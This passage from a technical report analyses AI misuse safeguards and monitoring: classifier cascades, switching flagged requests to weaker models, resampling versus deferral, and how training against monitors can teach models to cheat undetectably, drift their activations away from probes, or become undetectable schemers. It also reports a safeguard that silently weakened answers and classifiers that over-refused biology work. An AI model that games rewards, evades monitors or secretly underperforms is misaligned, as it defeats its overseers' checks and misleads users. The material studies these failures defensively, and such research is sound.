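| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

In the cascade of two classifiers, the small one cost about a third as much as the larger one and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. By the formula, the pair cost 0.43 times as much as running the larger classifier on all traffic, and the small one accounted for 77% of that cost. Sending fewer cases to the larger classifier could therefore save little more. Replacing the small classifier with a probe, which costs almost nothing, and passing on 5.5% of traffic should have cut the pair's cost by a factor of 7.9, and Cunningham and colleagues measured a factor of about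 8. If the older design still added 23.7% to running costs, the final one would add less than 1%.

Only about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe passed on to the classifier ended in a refusal. The system adds the two scores together, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45, rather than letting the classifier overrule the probe. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a classifier ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than two classifiers did, and that combining the probe with a small classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. They chose the weights using the test set, which may make the result look slightly better than it is, though equal weights worked almost as well.

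The table also shows that most of the drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% came before the cascade. The 0.38% comes from the original paper, but the same type of system refused only 0.073% in the later comparison. There is less evidence on attacks than on cost. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older design. With only one discovery, the final system's true rate could still be as high as the older design's.

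In the cascade described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then decides whether the content is dangerous. A topic is easier to recognise than harmful intent, so the classifier should miss less than one that looked for harm directly, but it also sends much legitimate work to the reasoning model. The outside testers SecureBio found that Astra and its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests they should refuse and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones. The figures for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol were 66.2% and 99%. If one request in 100 were harmful, the newer system would refuse about 22 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stopped. Ordinary users' harmless questions are probably easier to recognise as harmless than the test's, so the actual number may be lower.

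### Continuing on a weaker model

Several products now answer flagged requests with a less capable model. This changes the point at which intervening makes sense. Suppose the weaker model preserves a share v of the benefit B of a good answer and can't do the harm H of a bad one. Switching is then better than delivering the original output when the chance p that it is bad satisfies

p > (1 − v)·B / ((1 − v)·B + H).

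If H is 1,000 times B, a system that can only refuse should do so when the probability of harm exceeds about 0.1%. If a weaker model preserves 80% of the benefit, the system should switch to it above about 0.02%. The operator can therefore set a much lower threshold and accept more false alarms.

Anthropic did this when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests, and users saw a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

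Fable 5's biology classifier at first blocked almost every biology question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. An update in August cut the number of biology requests switched to another model, Claude Opus 5, by about 85%, mostly by letting Fable 5 answer everyday health questions and help with schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

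Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that after a flagged conversation switches to a weaker model, it stays there until the user changes it back. Even then, the original request may trigger another switch because it is still part of the conversation. The classifiers also read files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never wrote can trigger them. Users pay for the weaker model's answer and, in some categories, for the blocked request too. If a user turns off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead.

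The weaker model has its own classifiers, so a request can be flagged again after the switch. Some flagged requests are blocked outright instead of being sent to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists attempts to extract Opus 5's private reasoning among these. On Opus 5.5, sensitive biology requests go to Opus 5. This difference makes sense because a weaker model can be useful to a biologist, but it would also give some help to a person trying to copy a model's reasoning.

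Fortune (2026) reported that one of Fable 5's original safeguards had the model itself give a deliberately weakened answer to some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what the user asks or say that it won't. Users also can't report false alarms if they never see the flag. Anthropic's help page now includes a narrow set of these tasks among the requests that switch visibly.

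Later models have kept the same basic design. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model was more capable, though its safeguards produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch. Organisations with a legitimate need can instead apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

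OpenAI has used both automatic and optional switching to weaker models. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that in April 2026, OpenAI's coding tool Codex sent suspicious requests to the less capable GPT-5.2, and repeated flags could move all of a user's requests there. Developers reported dozens of false alarms on legitimate work. GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones, and OpenAI lets the user choose between waiting for an extra check and retrying on Luna, a faster and weaker model. But after many risky-looking requests, the extra check can apply to everything the user asks, including unrelated questions.

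Outside developers can face a harsher penalty. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that too many suspicious requests can lead to a temporary loss of access. If a company doesn't label its traffic by end user, one person's requests can cause the whole organisation to lose access.

### Which step should come first?

After the monitor flags an output, the system could sample again from the same model and hand the task to the trusted model only if the monitor flags the second output too, or it could hand the task over immediately. The comparison below uses the running example's single monitor and the trusted model that solves 70% of tasks and fails harmlessly. As before, failures are either equally likely on every prompt or clustered on 111 difficult ones.

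| Failures | After a flag | Good outputs delivered | Bad outputs delivered | Cases for the trusted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Resample once, then hand over | 9,987 | 10 | 8 |
| Even | Hand over at once | 9,904 | 10 | 288 |
| Clustered | Resample once, then hand over | 9,959 | 18 | 77 |
| Clustered | Hand over at once | 9,904 | 10 | 288 |

When failures are spread evenly, resampling first delivers 84 more good outputs and, on average, less than a third of an extra bad one. It is the better order unless a bad output does more than about 290 times as much harm as a good one does good. When failures are clustered, resampling first delivers 55 more good outputs but 8 more bad ones, so that threshold falls to about 7 times.

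When failures are clustered, adding the cheap check further weakens the case for resampling. If the two checks make independent errors, 88 of the 108 outputs that both flag are bad, and all 88 come from the difficult prompts. Requiring both flags has already removed most of the false alarms, which resampling is best at fixing. Resampling first would now gain only about 2 good outputs and let through about 9 more bad ones.

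The right order of steps therefore depends on why outputs fail. A coding model that occasionally takes a shortcut will often produce honest work on the next attempt. But when a user asks for help with a cyberattack, any answer that complies is dangerous, so regenerating with the same model only adds another chance that the monitor will miss one. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards against misuse fit this reasoning, since they respond to a confirmed flag by switching models or blocking the answer.

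An operator who doesn't know which kind of failure is more common can regenerate flagged outputs in a trial, without delivering them, and count how many the monitor flags again. If it flags many of them again, handing over first is safer.

### Delay and actions that can't be undone

Checks also delay answers. If a model takes 30 seconds to write an answer and the system holds it until a monitor has read all of it, every user waits at least 30 seconds for the first word. A system that shows the text as the model writes it can delay only suspicious answers. OpenAI does this with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. When a classifier reading the model's activations detects a possible problem, the system pauses the text while another check decides whether to continue or block it. If such a check took two seconds and the classifier flagged 5.5% of answers, as Anthropic's probe does, the average delay across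 all answers would be about a tenth of a second, but each flagged answer would be delayed by two seconds.

Resampling adds 30 seconds if the flag comes at the end. It can't take back text the user has already read, so an operator who wants to replace bad answers has to wait longer before showing any answer. Handing the request to a person may take minutes or hours, and most chatbot users would probably prefer a quick refusal.

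For agents, delay is also a safety problem, because the agent may keep working while the monitor checks its earlier actions. OpenAI monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use in Codex, ChatGPT and its main developer interface, at what it calls "significant compute cost". The monitor runs alongside the agent and can pause or end a conversation, but OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. If an agent acted every five seconds and the monitor were 30 seconds behind, the agent could take six more actions after a harmful one. For some developer requests, the system can't link the steps into a single record or pause the work automatically, so it can only send an alert.

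The alternative is to check each action before the agent carries it out. At two seconds per check, this would add 100 seconds to a 50-step task. If only three of the steps were irreversible, such as sending an email or making a payment, the operator could check those three in advance and the rest afterwards, adding only six seconds. OpenAI's stricter advice to developers of cybersecurity agents is to review every proposed tool call before it runs and pause risky or unclear changes for a person to approve. If the review system is unavailable, the agent should not act.

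If a flag moves the rest of a task to a weaker model, one false flag can lower the quality of every later step. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of good steps, independently of one another, about 5% of faultless 50-step tasks will be switched to the weaker model. Returning to the stronger model after each flagged step would preserve more of its benefit, but only if the text that caused the flag doesn't set off the monitor again.

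Resampling and deferral work only if the system can return to its state before the flagged action. For files and code, the operator can regularly save a copy of the agent's workspace and restore one after a flag. The restored copy must date from before the harmful plan began. If nobody can tell when that was, or if the agent has already changed something outside the workspace, the safest response is to stop the agent and have a person inspect what it has done.

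## Can rejected outputs still shape the model through training?

Refusing, regenerating and deferring don't change the model's weights, but they produce a record of which outputs the monitor accepted and which it flagged. If that record later affects training, the model comes under pressure to satisfy the monitor, even though nobody wrote a penalty for flagged outputs. For example, a developer might fine-tune the model on accepted outputs, give no reward for blocked ones, drop flagged attempts from a reinforcement-learning batch, or release the version with the fewest flags.

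### Fine-tuning on accepted outputs

Fine-tuning here means training a model to imitate a set of example outputs. A company with a working monitor can collect plenty of examples by saving every output that passes. Suppose the model in the running example learned to reproduce its accepted outputs exactly. Its bad outputs would fall from 100 in 10,000 to about 10, all of them misses. If the monitor makes the same mistakes each time, a second round would change nothing, since everything the model now wrote would pass. The monitor alone therefore favors misses over good outputs very little, but a lack of flags would no longer be evidence that the model behaves well.

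Developers usually also want examples that succeed at the task, and this much more strongly favours cheating that the monitor misses. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 attempts at coding problems, 9,900 are honest, and 35% of those pass the tests. The other 100 cheat, and all of them pass. The monitor wrongly flags 2% of the honest attempts. It always catches one kind of cheat, used in 90 of the 100, and never catches the other kind, used in the remaining 10. The developer fine-tunes the model on unflagged attempts that pass the tests, then repeats the process on new problems.

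The first round keeps about 3,396 honest solutions and 10 undetected cheats. If the model copies this mix of honest work and cheating, undetected cheats rise from 0.10% of its attempts to 0.29%. In every round, their odds against honest work grow by a factor of

1 / (p(1 − f)) = 1 / (0.35 × 0.98) ≈ 2.9,

where p is the success rate of honest attempts and f is the false-alarm rate.

| Rounds of fine-tuning | Cheats in 10,000 attempts | Flags in 10,000 attempts |
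|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 288 |
| 1 | 29 | 199 |
| 3 | 244 | 195 |
| 6 | 3,828 | 123 |
| 8 | 8,406 | 32 |

Cheating falls at first, because the kind the monitor detects disappears, and then rises far above its original level. The number of flags falls throughout, and after the first round every flag is a false alarm.

Growth would be slower if fine-tuning also made honest work more successful. If honest work succeeded 70% of the time, the growth factor would be about 1.5. Which cheats the monitor misses matters even more. If it missed a random 10% of all cheats, the number of cheats would fall from 100 to 29, then to 9, then to 2 or 3.

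The way the developer collects examples also affects how many bad answers enter the training set. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) explains that on problems a model rarely solves, an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong, and heavy sampling gives wrong answers more chances to be accepted. In the earlier example of clustered failures, if the developer resampled each of the 10,000 prompts until an answer was accepted, the training set would contain 53 bad answers, compared with 10 if it kept only accepted first attempts. The developer could leave out prompts that needed several attempts, but the model often has the most to learn from those.

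A small number of misses can have a large effect later. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but they could cheat by editing the puzzle or its tests. The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. An exact check, not used in the selection, showed that about 1.2% of these were cheats. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on this set, then used reinforcement learning with a reward for passing the tests.

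Just after fine-tuning, the models almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B rose to 80% to 90%, and in the final evaluation they exceeded 96%. Neither model had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. Llama3.1-8B resisted cheating with or without the fine-tuning, so the effect depends on the model. When Khalifa and colleagues used the exact check to remove the cheats before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, its cheating stayed near zero. It also solved about 78% of the problems, more than with any other remedy they tried.

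The filter in that study was a set of tests, and the examples came from a different model, but bad outputs that a monitor misses could enter a training set in the same way. A developer who checked for cheating only after fine-tuning would have found almost none.

False alarms do much less harm to a training set than misses. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on equal-sized sets of programs with different shares of wrong ones. Entirely correct sets raised the share of new problems solved by 7.4 percentage points, while sets with half of the programs wrong raised it by 3.6 points. In another comparison, replacing a quarter of the correct programs with wrong ones lowered the share solved by 1.6 points. Withholding three quarters of the correct programs caused no measurable loss, provided that enough remained to fill the set.

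A developer who trains on accepted outputs should therefore flag far more outputs than users would tolerate in the product. The wrong programs in this study were ordinary mistakes, so the figures may understate the harm from undetected cheating, which earns reward in later training.

Repeated rounds of training on filtered outputs can work well when the filter makes few errors. Zhou and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write small video games, using only the games that launched without errors as training data. After three rounds, the share of its games that launched without errors rose from 8.8% to 42.2% on types of game absent from its training. A looser check, which accepted almost everything, produced no improvement in its first round. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), Strozzi used an exact check to select the training data and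 found more modest gains. On the easier of two problem sets, the share of problems solved at least once in eight tries rose by 7.2 percentage points in the first round and another 1.9 in the second.

### What remains after filtering

Removing every bad output from the training data may not remove all of the tendency that produced them. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included an incorrect test. A system prompt encouraged the model to pass the tests even if this meant writing special cases for them, and 28% of its solutions contained such special cases. The researchers used a language-model judge and manual checks to keep only the honest solutions, which left 146 examples.

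They then fine-tuned the same model on these examples without the encouraging prompt. The new model cheated significantly more often than the original on other problems of the same kind. When they left the prompt in the training examples, cheating fell.

The reasoning that accompanied the honest solutions probably explains part of the result. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, and about a third said the model intended to pass them. Azarbal and colleagues suggest that training on such reasoning led the model to think more often about passing the tests, and sometimes to cheat. GPT-4.1, which already cheated often, cheated less after training on the same examples. But in every model they tried, removing the encouraging prompt produced more cheating than keeping it. The evidence comes from one kind of task, and the researchers do not think this mechanism explains why today's frontier models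 cheat.

Other tendencies might also survive such a filter. Khalifa and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which Claude models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety-related code. If a developer removed only the cheats from such a model's outputs and trained a second model on the rest, the second model could still learn some of the first model's other behaviour. Checking each output separately for cheating would not detect this.

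### Training on a trusted model's corrections

A system that hands flagged cases to a stronger model also collects better answers to them, and training the main model on these corrections could reduce its errors. The corrections only cover errors the monitor detects, however. In the running example, the developer could collect corrections for up to 90 bad outputs but none for the 10 the monitor missed. If training fixed only the kinds of error it covered, users would still receive those 10, though training might also improve the model more generally and fix some of them.

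Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tried such a loop in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, using Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers without seeing the correct ones. In every round, its verdicts suggested that about 3% of the answers delivered to users were wrong, but the true figure ranged from 14% to 32%. The true figure for an untrained copy of the system stayed near 13%.

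The fine-tuning itself damaged the model, probably because it concentrated on the hardest problems and on answers written in another style. The researchers ran the training only once, so the exact pattern could differ in another run. But the gap between the judge's estimate and the truth was much larger than differences between runs would plausibly explain.

Rajput and colleagues ran a simulation in which training improved the model. The true error rate among delivered answers fell from 33% to 25% when they trained only on corrections, but only to 30% when they also trained on accepted answers. The simulated checker measured an error rate below 5% in both cases. It missed errors only in a fixed group of inputs, so the simulation shows that training on accepted answers can preserve more errors, but not how large the effect would be in a real language model.

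### Blocked answers that earn nothing

If a developer leaves the product's filter on during reinforcement learning, a blocked answer can't complete the task, so it earns no reward. Blocked answers could also earn low reward if user ratings feed into training and people rate refusals poorly.

The earlier example of 16 coding attempts shows how this compares with a deliberate penalty. Each figure below shows how far an attempt's reward is from the group average.

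| Attempts | No monitor | Penalty of 3.0 | Blocked, no reward | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 honest, tests passed | +1.13 | +2.06 | +2.22 | +1.64 |
| 6 honest, tests failed | −1.88 | −0.94 | −0.78 | −1.36 |
| 5 cheating, flagged | +1.13 | −0.94 | −1.28 | Not used |
| 1 cheating, missed | +1.13 | +2.06 | +2.22 | +1.64 |

Blocking is slightly harsher than the penalty here, because a penalised cheat still gets 0.5 for compiling, while a blocked one gets nothing. Both push the model away from cheats the monitor detects and toward the one it misses, so blocking can lead to obfuscation just as a deliberate penalty can.

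Blocking also makes false alarms more harmful. A good answer that the monitor blocks would count against the model, whereas a developer building a fine-tuning set would just leave it out. Zhou and colleagues tested this by switching to GRPO and withholding the reward from a quarter of the correct programs. By the end, 60.8% of the model's training attempts were correct, compared with 69.6% under an error-free check.

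With the error-free check, the model learned nothing from nearly half of the groups because every attempt in them earned the same reward. False alarms cut that share to 14%, but much of the added signal pushed the model away from correct programs. False alarms also seemed to harm performance on new problems more than an equal rate of misses did, though the difference was inconclusive.

The effect of misses over a whole training run depends partly on how common they are at the start. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study a check that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are misses. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which a small change to the weights most increases the log-probability of correct answers, misses and rejected answers respectively. With very small training steps, q grows exactly when

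(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term measures whether learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also makes misses more likely relative to correct answers. It can be negative, in which case ordinary progress on the task makes misses relatively less likely. The second term is never negative, and it increases with q if the directions stay the same. Misses can therefore reinforce themselves once they are common enough.

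Moya and colleagues found this pattern in a simple simulated learner. When misses made up 10% of accepted answers at the start, the true success rate rose. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. They also trained a small language model with a check that looked at only part of each answer. By the end, the check accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, of which only 2.2% were correct. The researchers made this case deliberately extreme by first training the model on equal numbers of correct answers and misses.

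They also prove that the problem can't be detected from the training record if it contains only the outputs, the check's verdicts and quantities derived from the model. Training would proceed identically in a world where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong, as long as the check gives the same verdicts in both. An alarm that used only the record would therefore go off equally often in either world. The result doesn't apply to a reviewer who has other information about correctness, which is why independent checks are useful.

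### Dropping flagged attempts from the batch

With screening, training still reinforces the undetected cheat in the group of 16 as much as an honest success, so whether screening helps depends on how the model would otherwise have escaped detection.

Wong and colleagues compared screening with two kinds of penalty. A thresholded penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every flagged answer, while a progressive penalty grows with the monitor's score, even below the threshold. They trained Qwen3-4B ten times in each setting with different random seeds, and generated 256 answers at every step. Screened answers had no effect on the reward comparison, but the KL penalty still applied to them.

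The researchers measured the strength of each method's training signal by dividing the average penalty by the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps. Stronger signals were correlated with less cheating (−0.65) and, much more weakly, with more drift in the model's activations away from what a probe could detect (−0.24).

Screening with a probe removed the drift completely, but cheats whose text the probe already misclassified still spread in some runs. Screening with a language-model judge did not help. This fits the same explanation, because a judge reads only the text, so shifting activations cannot affect its verdict.

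Even when Wong and colleagues used the true labels to screen out every cheat, 4 of the 10 runs still ended in cheating. They counted an attempt as a cheat only if it replaced the tests and did not also solve the problem. Attempts that replaced the tests but contained a correct solution stayed in the batch and earned full reward, so training continued to encourage replacing the tests. Developers who screen should therefore also drop attempts that take the forbidden action, even when their solutions are correct.

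This means flagging more attempts, but false alarms do less harm with screening than with a penalty. In one run with a penalty and a low threshold, the probe at first flagged about 60% of attempts, even though the model never cheated. As the model learned to avoid these false alarms, its activations drifted. Afterwards, the probe caught only 48% of cheats in a separate test set, down from 89%. With screening, those false alarms would have shrunk the batch and might have slowed learning, but they would not have rewarded the model for changing its activations.

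The other two tasks gave mixed results. In the medical task, the model answered patients who suggested a diagnosis, and it earned partial reward for agreeing with a wrong suggestion. An ordinary probe penalty did not make it agree less often. With screening, easier questions and a lower probe threshold, the rate of agreement with wrong suggestions was 22 percentage points lower than without a monitor, and about the same as in a model trained without the loophole. Accuracy fell by about one point. At that threshold, the probe flagged 48% of good answers in a test set, which would be unacceptable in a product.

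The third task was to write short biographies, and the reward gave too much weight to detail, so the model learned to invent facts. The improved probe method reduced the rate of invention by only 9 points, and a penalty would have done slightly better than screening. The probe had caught 68% of the bad biographies in its training data but only about 30% of those produced during the runs. A more capable judge with a lower threshold, used as a penalty, reduced the rate by 86 points. Dropping flagged outputs does not help much when the monitor misses most of the bad ones.

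Screening should work best with a monitor whose misses follow no pattern. Penalties worked best with such a monitor in simulations by Wong and colleagues, and the fine-tuning calculation suggests the same conclusion.

All of these results come from one model with 4 billion parameters, which answered without written reasoning. Such a study can show that an ordinary penalty can shift activations or that perfect labels can fail to prevent cheating. Ten seeds per setting make it unlikely that one unusual ordering of the data produced the main results, but the rates remain uncertain. Screening with perfect labels failed in 4 of 10 runs, so its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

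Results from one small model can't establish how often a frontier model would do the same. Larger models may find subtler ways to earn reward, and probes may be harder to train for them. The loopholes were also known in advance and easy to label, so every miss could be measured. In a real training run, a developer would rarely know so precisely what to look for.

### Choosing the version with the fewest flags

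Developers typically train several versions of a model and release one. If they choose the version with the fewest flags, the monitor's verdicts influence the released model even if no version was trained on them.

In the running example, the monitor flags 288 of the original model's 10,000 outputs. It would flag only about 199 from the hypothetical retrained model, all false alarms, because it misses all 40 of that model's bad outputs. A developer who chose the model with fewer flags would therefore release the one that delivers more bad outputs.

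The risk grows with the number of versions compared. Suppose that 2% of training runs produce a version whose misbehaviour the monitor can't detect, and that such a version always has the fewest flags. A developer who picked a version at random would release a version like this 2% of the time. Choosing the version with the fewest flags out of ten would raise this to 18%. If the developer instead picked at random from all versions with flags below a fixed limit, and 80% of versions passed, the chance would be only 2.5%. A threshold has the same advantage over best-of-n for individual outputs.

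A developer who studies the flags, adjusts the training data and retrains the model is also selecting among versions of it, one after another. Each adjustment might fix the underlying problem or only hide it from the monitor. Fifty rounds of adjustment could create as much selection pressure to evade the monitor as choosing among fifty versions trained at once.

### Keeping the filter separate

The most direct way to keep a monitor's verdicts out of fine-tuning data is to choose the examples before the monitor acts, by sampling at random from everything the model wrote. The developer then has to find the bad examples in some other way. If the task has an exact check, the developer can do this in a single pass over a fixed dataset, as in the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues. If it doesn't, human review of 10,000 examples would cost $25,000 at the earlier price of $2.50 per output. A company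 could also exclude all user traffic from training, but it would lose its most realistic examples.

During reinforcement learning, the developer can run the monitor without letting it block anything or change the reward. This takes about as much computation as any other monitoring and preserves the flags as evidence. But training then rewards even the cheats that the monitor detects. OpenAI's unpenalised agent, for example, cheated more and more, although the monitor still detected nearly all of it. The developer therefore has to close loopholes in the tasks and keep the agent in an isolated environment, where actions that the filter would have blocked can do no damage.

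If some monitor has to influence training, the product should rely on a different one. This means building and maintaining two monitors, and the second may not stay as independent as it seems. The judges that Wong and colleagues kept out of training lost about three quarters as much accuracy as the judge used for the penalty. A probe that reads a different part of the model may be less affected by drift. When the researchers trained against a probe on layer 22 of the model's 36 layers, probes on layers 9, 27 and 35 showed little or no loss from drift. Such a probe could still misclassify the same kinds of text as the one used in training.

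Separation also requires random reviews of unflagged outputs. Early in the fine-tuning calculation, when undetected cheats make up 0.1% of attempts, a reviewer would need to examine about 3,000 unflagged outputs to have a 95% chance of finding one cheat, which would take 250 hours and cost $7,500. After three rounds, about 120 reviews would be enough, costing $300, and after six rounds, ten reviews would almost certainly find a cheat. Small audits between rounds would probably miss the start of the growth in cheating but would catch it well before cheating became common.

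Correcting the model takes many more reviews than discovering that something is wrong. Moya and colleagues used audit labels to steer their small language model away from misses. When they audited a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct. Auditing at that rate would cost about $6,000 per 10,000 outputs for the model in the running example.

In the simulation by Rajput and colleagues, random audits of 40% of cases reduced the error rate only from 25% to 22%, because most audits fell on cases the checker already handled well. Four checkers with different weaknesses reduced the error rate to 14% but required four checks for every answer.

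To choose between versions, the developer can set a limit on flags in advance and pick among the versions below it on grounds other than flags. The developer can then run a held-out monitor on the chosen version as a final check. If that version fails, using the details of the failure to fix it would make the held-out monitor part of the training process. The developer must then either fix the problem without those details, which is harder, or build a new monitor for the next final check.

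## When is it worth training against a monitor all the same?

A developer can also use a held-out monitor to reject whole models, much as a deployed system rejects single outputs. In 2025, Matt MacDermott argued that this is much safer than training a model to satisfy the monitor. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises his argument, which rests on a few explicit assumptions. Training against the monitor becomes more attractive where those assumptions fail.

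### Discarding models that fail a test

MacDermott supposes that a developer has a list of training ideas, 10% of which would produce an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers intend. A test for misalignment correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. However, a misaligned model that fails the test needs only a small change to its weights to pass while remaining misaligned.

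Suppose the developer picks ideas at random, discards every model that fails and keeps the first one that passes. Of every 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones would pass, and so would 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. The model the developer keeps therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

If the developer instead penalises models for failing the test during training, each misaligned model will probably learn the small change it needs to pass. Every model would then pass, but only about 10% would be aligned, as before. The 50% follows mathematically from the assumptions, while the 10% is a prediction about where training will lead, and MacDermott is less certain of it.

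Discarding models puts limited pressure on the test for the same reason that resampling puts limited pressure on a monitor. Since 18% of models pass, discarding the rest can make any given misaligned model at most 5.6 times as likely as it was before. Training, by contrast, could turn all 81 misaligned models that would have failed into models that pass.

MacDermott concedes that discarding models achieves little when aligned models are very rare and the test is poor. If 1% of ideas produce an aligned model, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Developers also use earlier test results to choose what to try next, which brings back some of the optimization pressure against the test. MacDermott expects this to matter much less than training on the test, because ordinary machine learning relies on the same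 practice and overfits only mildly to held-out test data.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, although the same people, using similar data and methods, would come up with most of the ideas. Suppose there is an even chance that 20% of the ideas work or that none do. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a developer who kept trying until a model passed would get an aligned one only 35% of the time. If the first pass came after ten failures, the chance would be 19%, because so many failures suggest that none of the ideas work.

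Retries are expensive, too. At an 18% pass rate, a developer needs 5.6 training runs on average to get a model that passes, which costs $56 billion at $10 billion per run. A developer who can afford three runs, and who releases the last model even if all three fail, ends up with an aligned model 23% of the time.

### Raising the base rate

A published reply to MacDermott accepts the arithmetic but disputes the conclusion that a developer should always keep the test out of training. However the developer trains the model,

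odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned).

In MacDermott's example, the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 9, so the odds after the test are even. Training on the test will usually lower the ratio, but it may also improve the odds before the test. Training is the better choice if it improves those odds by a larger factor than it lowers the ratio. The last row of this table shows an invented case where this happens.

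| Approach | Aligned before the test | Ratio of pass rates | Aligned after a pass | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard failures | 10% | 9 | 50% | 5.6 |
| Train on the test, which only hides misalignment | 10% | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| Train on the test, which also improves the model | 40% | 3 | 67% | 1.9 |

One reason the outcome in the last row could happen is that a model may be too weak early in training to fake its way past a test, so a penalty at that stage might change what it values. If those values persist as the model becomes more capable, training will have produced more aligned models, even though the test no longer provides much evidence about the finished ones.

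The small distance between failing and passing models isn't enough to predict where training will lead, either, because the outcome also depends on the rest of the reward. A light penalty for failing will change little if the rest of the reward is much higher for misaligned models that fail than for those that pass, but it could push many misaligned models into passing if the rest of the reward is about the same for both.

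Training can also make a test worse than useless, because misaligned models might come to pass it more often than aligned ones. For example, a developer might reward a model for confessing few mistakes. A mostly aligned model that still makes small errors would lose reward by admitting them, while a misaligned model could deny making any.

The reply also suggests that a developer with a good test and several attempts would do better to run the test on trial models, learn which training ideas are bad and abandon them. That wastes less than drawing from the same list of ideas again.

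Nobody has measured these base rates or pass rates for the alignment of a frontier model, so the reply shows that training on a test can be the better choice, but not how often it would be. The possibility is more than theoretical, because penalties have produced honest models in some experiments.

### Schemers that a monitor can and can't detect

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* derives a condition for the narrower case where the main danger is a schemer, a model that pursues goals its developers don't want and hides this from them. Suppose ordinary training produces an aligned model with probability A, a schemer that the monitor detects at least some of the time with probability W, and a schemer that the monitor never detects with probability S, where A + W + S = 1.

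Suppose that training against the monitor eliminates detectable schemers completely. Only aligned models and undetectable schemers remain, with new probabilities A′ and S′. Training may also change the balance between them by a factor R, so that

A′/S′ = R·A/S.

Because A′ and S′ add up to 1, the new chance of an undetectable schemer is

S′ = S / (S + R·A).

This is no higher than S when S + R·A is at least 1. Replacing 1 with A + W + S and rearranging gives the condition

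R ≥ 1 + W/A.

The W/A is there because removing detectable schemers redistributes their probability among the other models. Some runs that would have ended in a detectable schemer will instead end in an undetectable one, unless training favours aligned models strongly enough for them to take up all of that probability.

If A is 0.7, W is 0.2 and S is 0.1, training has to multiply the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers by at least 1.29.

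| Effect of training on the ratio (R) | Aligned | Undetectable schemer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 22% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 1.29 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 93% | 7% |

When R is 1, training raises the probability of an aligned model above its initial 70%, but also raises the probability of an undetectable schemer. One commenter pointed out that discarding every detectable schemer and starting again would have exactly the same effect, provided the attempts were independent. Ignoring the cost of the runs, training is therefore better than discarding models whenever R is above 1. The higher threshold of 1.29 applies to a developer who would otherwise keep the detectable schemer and continue monitoring it.

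The condition also shows how strong the assumptions in MacDermott's example are. If we ignore aligned models that fail the test by mistake, A is 0.10, W is 0.81 and S is 0.09 in that example. Training that only hides misalignment corresponds to an R of 0.1, while the condition requires at least 9.1.

A developer who catches more schemers should be more reluctant to train against the monitor. If W were 0.5 and A only 0.4, R would have to be at least 2.25. More examples of bad behaviour mean that more training runs could end in undetectable scheming, even though they might also seem to make training more effective. Many examples from a single version of a model are less worrying, though, than the same number spread across many versions.

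Under the condition, only undetectable schemers count as harmful, which is often too narrow. In the worked example with R at 1, training raises the chance of an undetectable schemer by 2.5 percentage points and removes a 20% chance of a detectable one. Training is therefore worthwhile if a detectable schemer does more than an eighth as much harm as an undetectable one. A monitor that catches a schemer only some of the time may well let it do that much harm. The developer has much less reason to train against a monitor that reliably stops the schemer's harmful actions.

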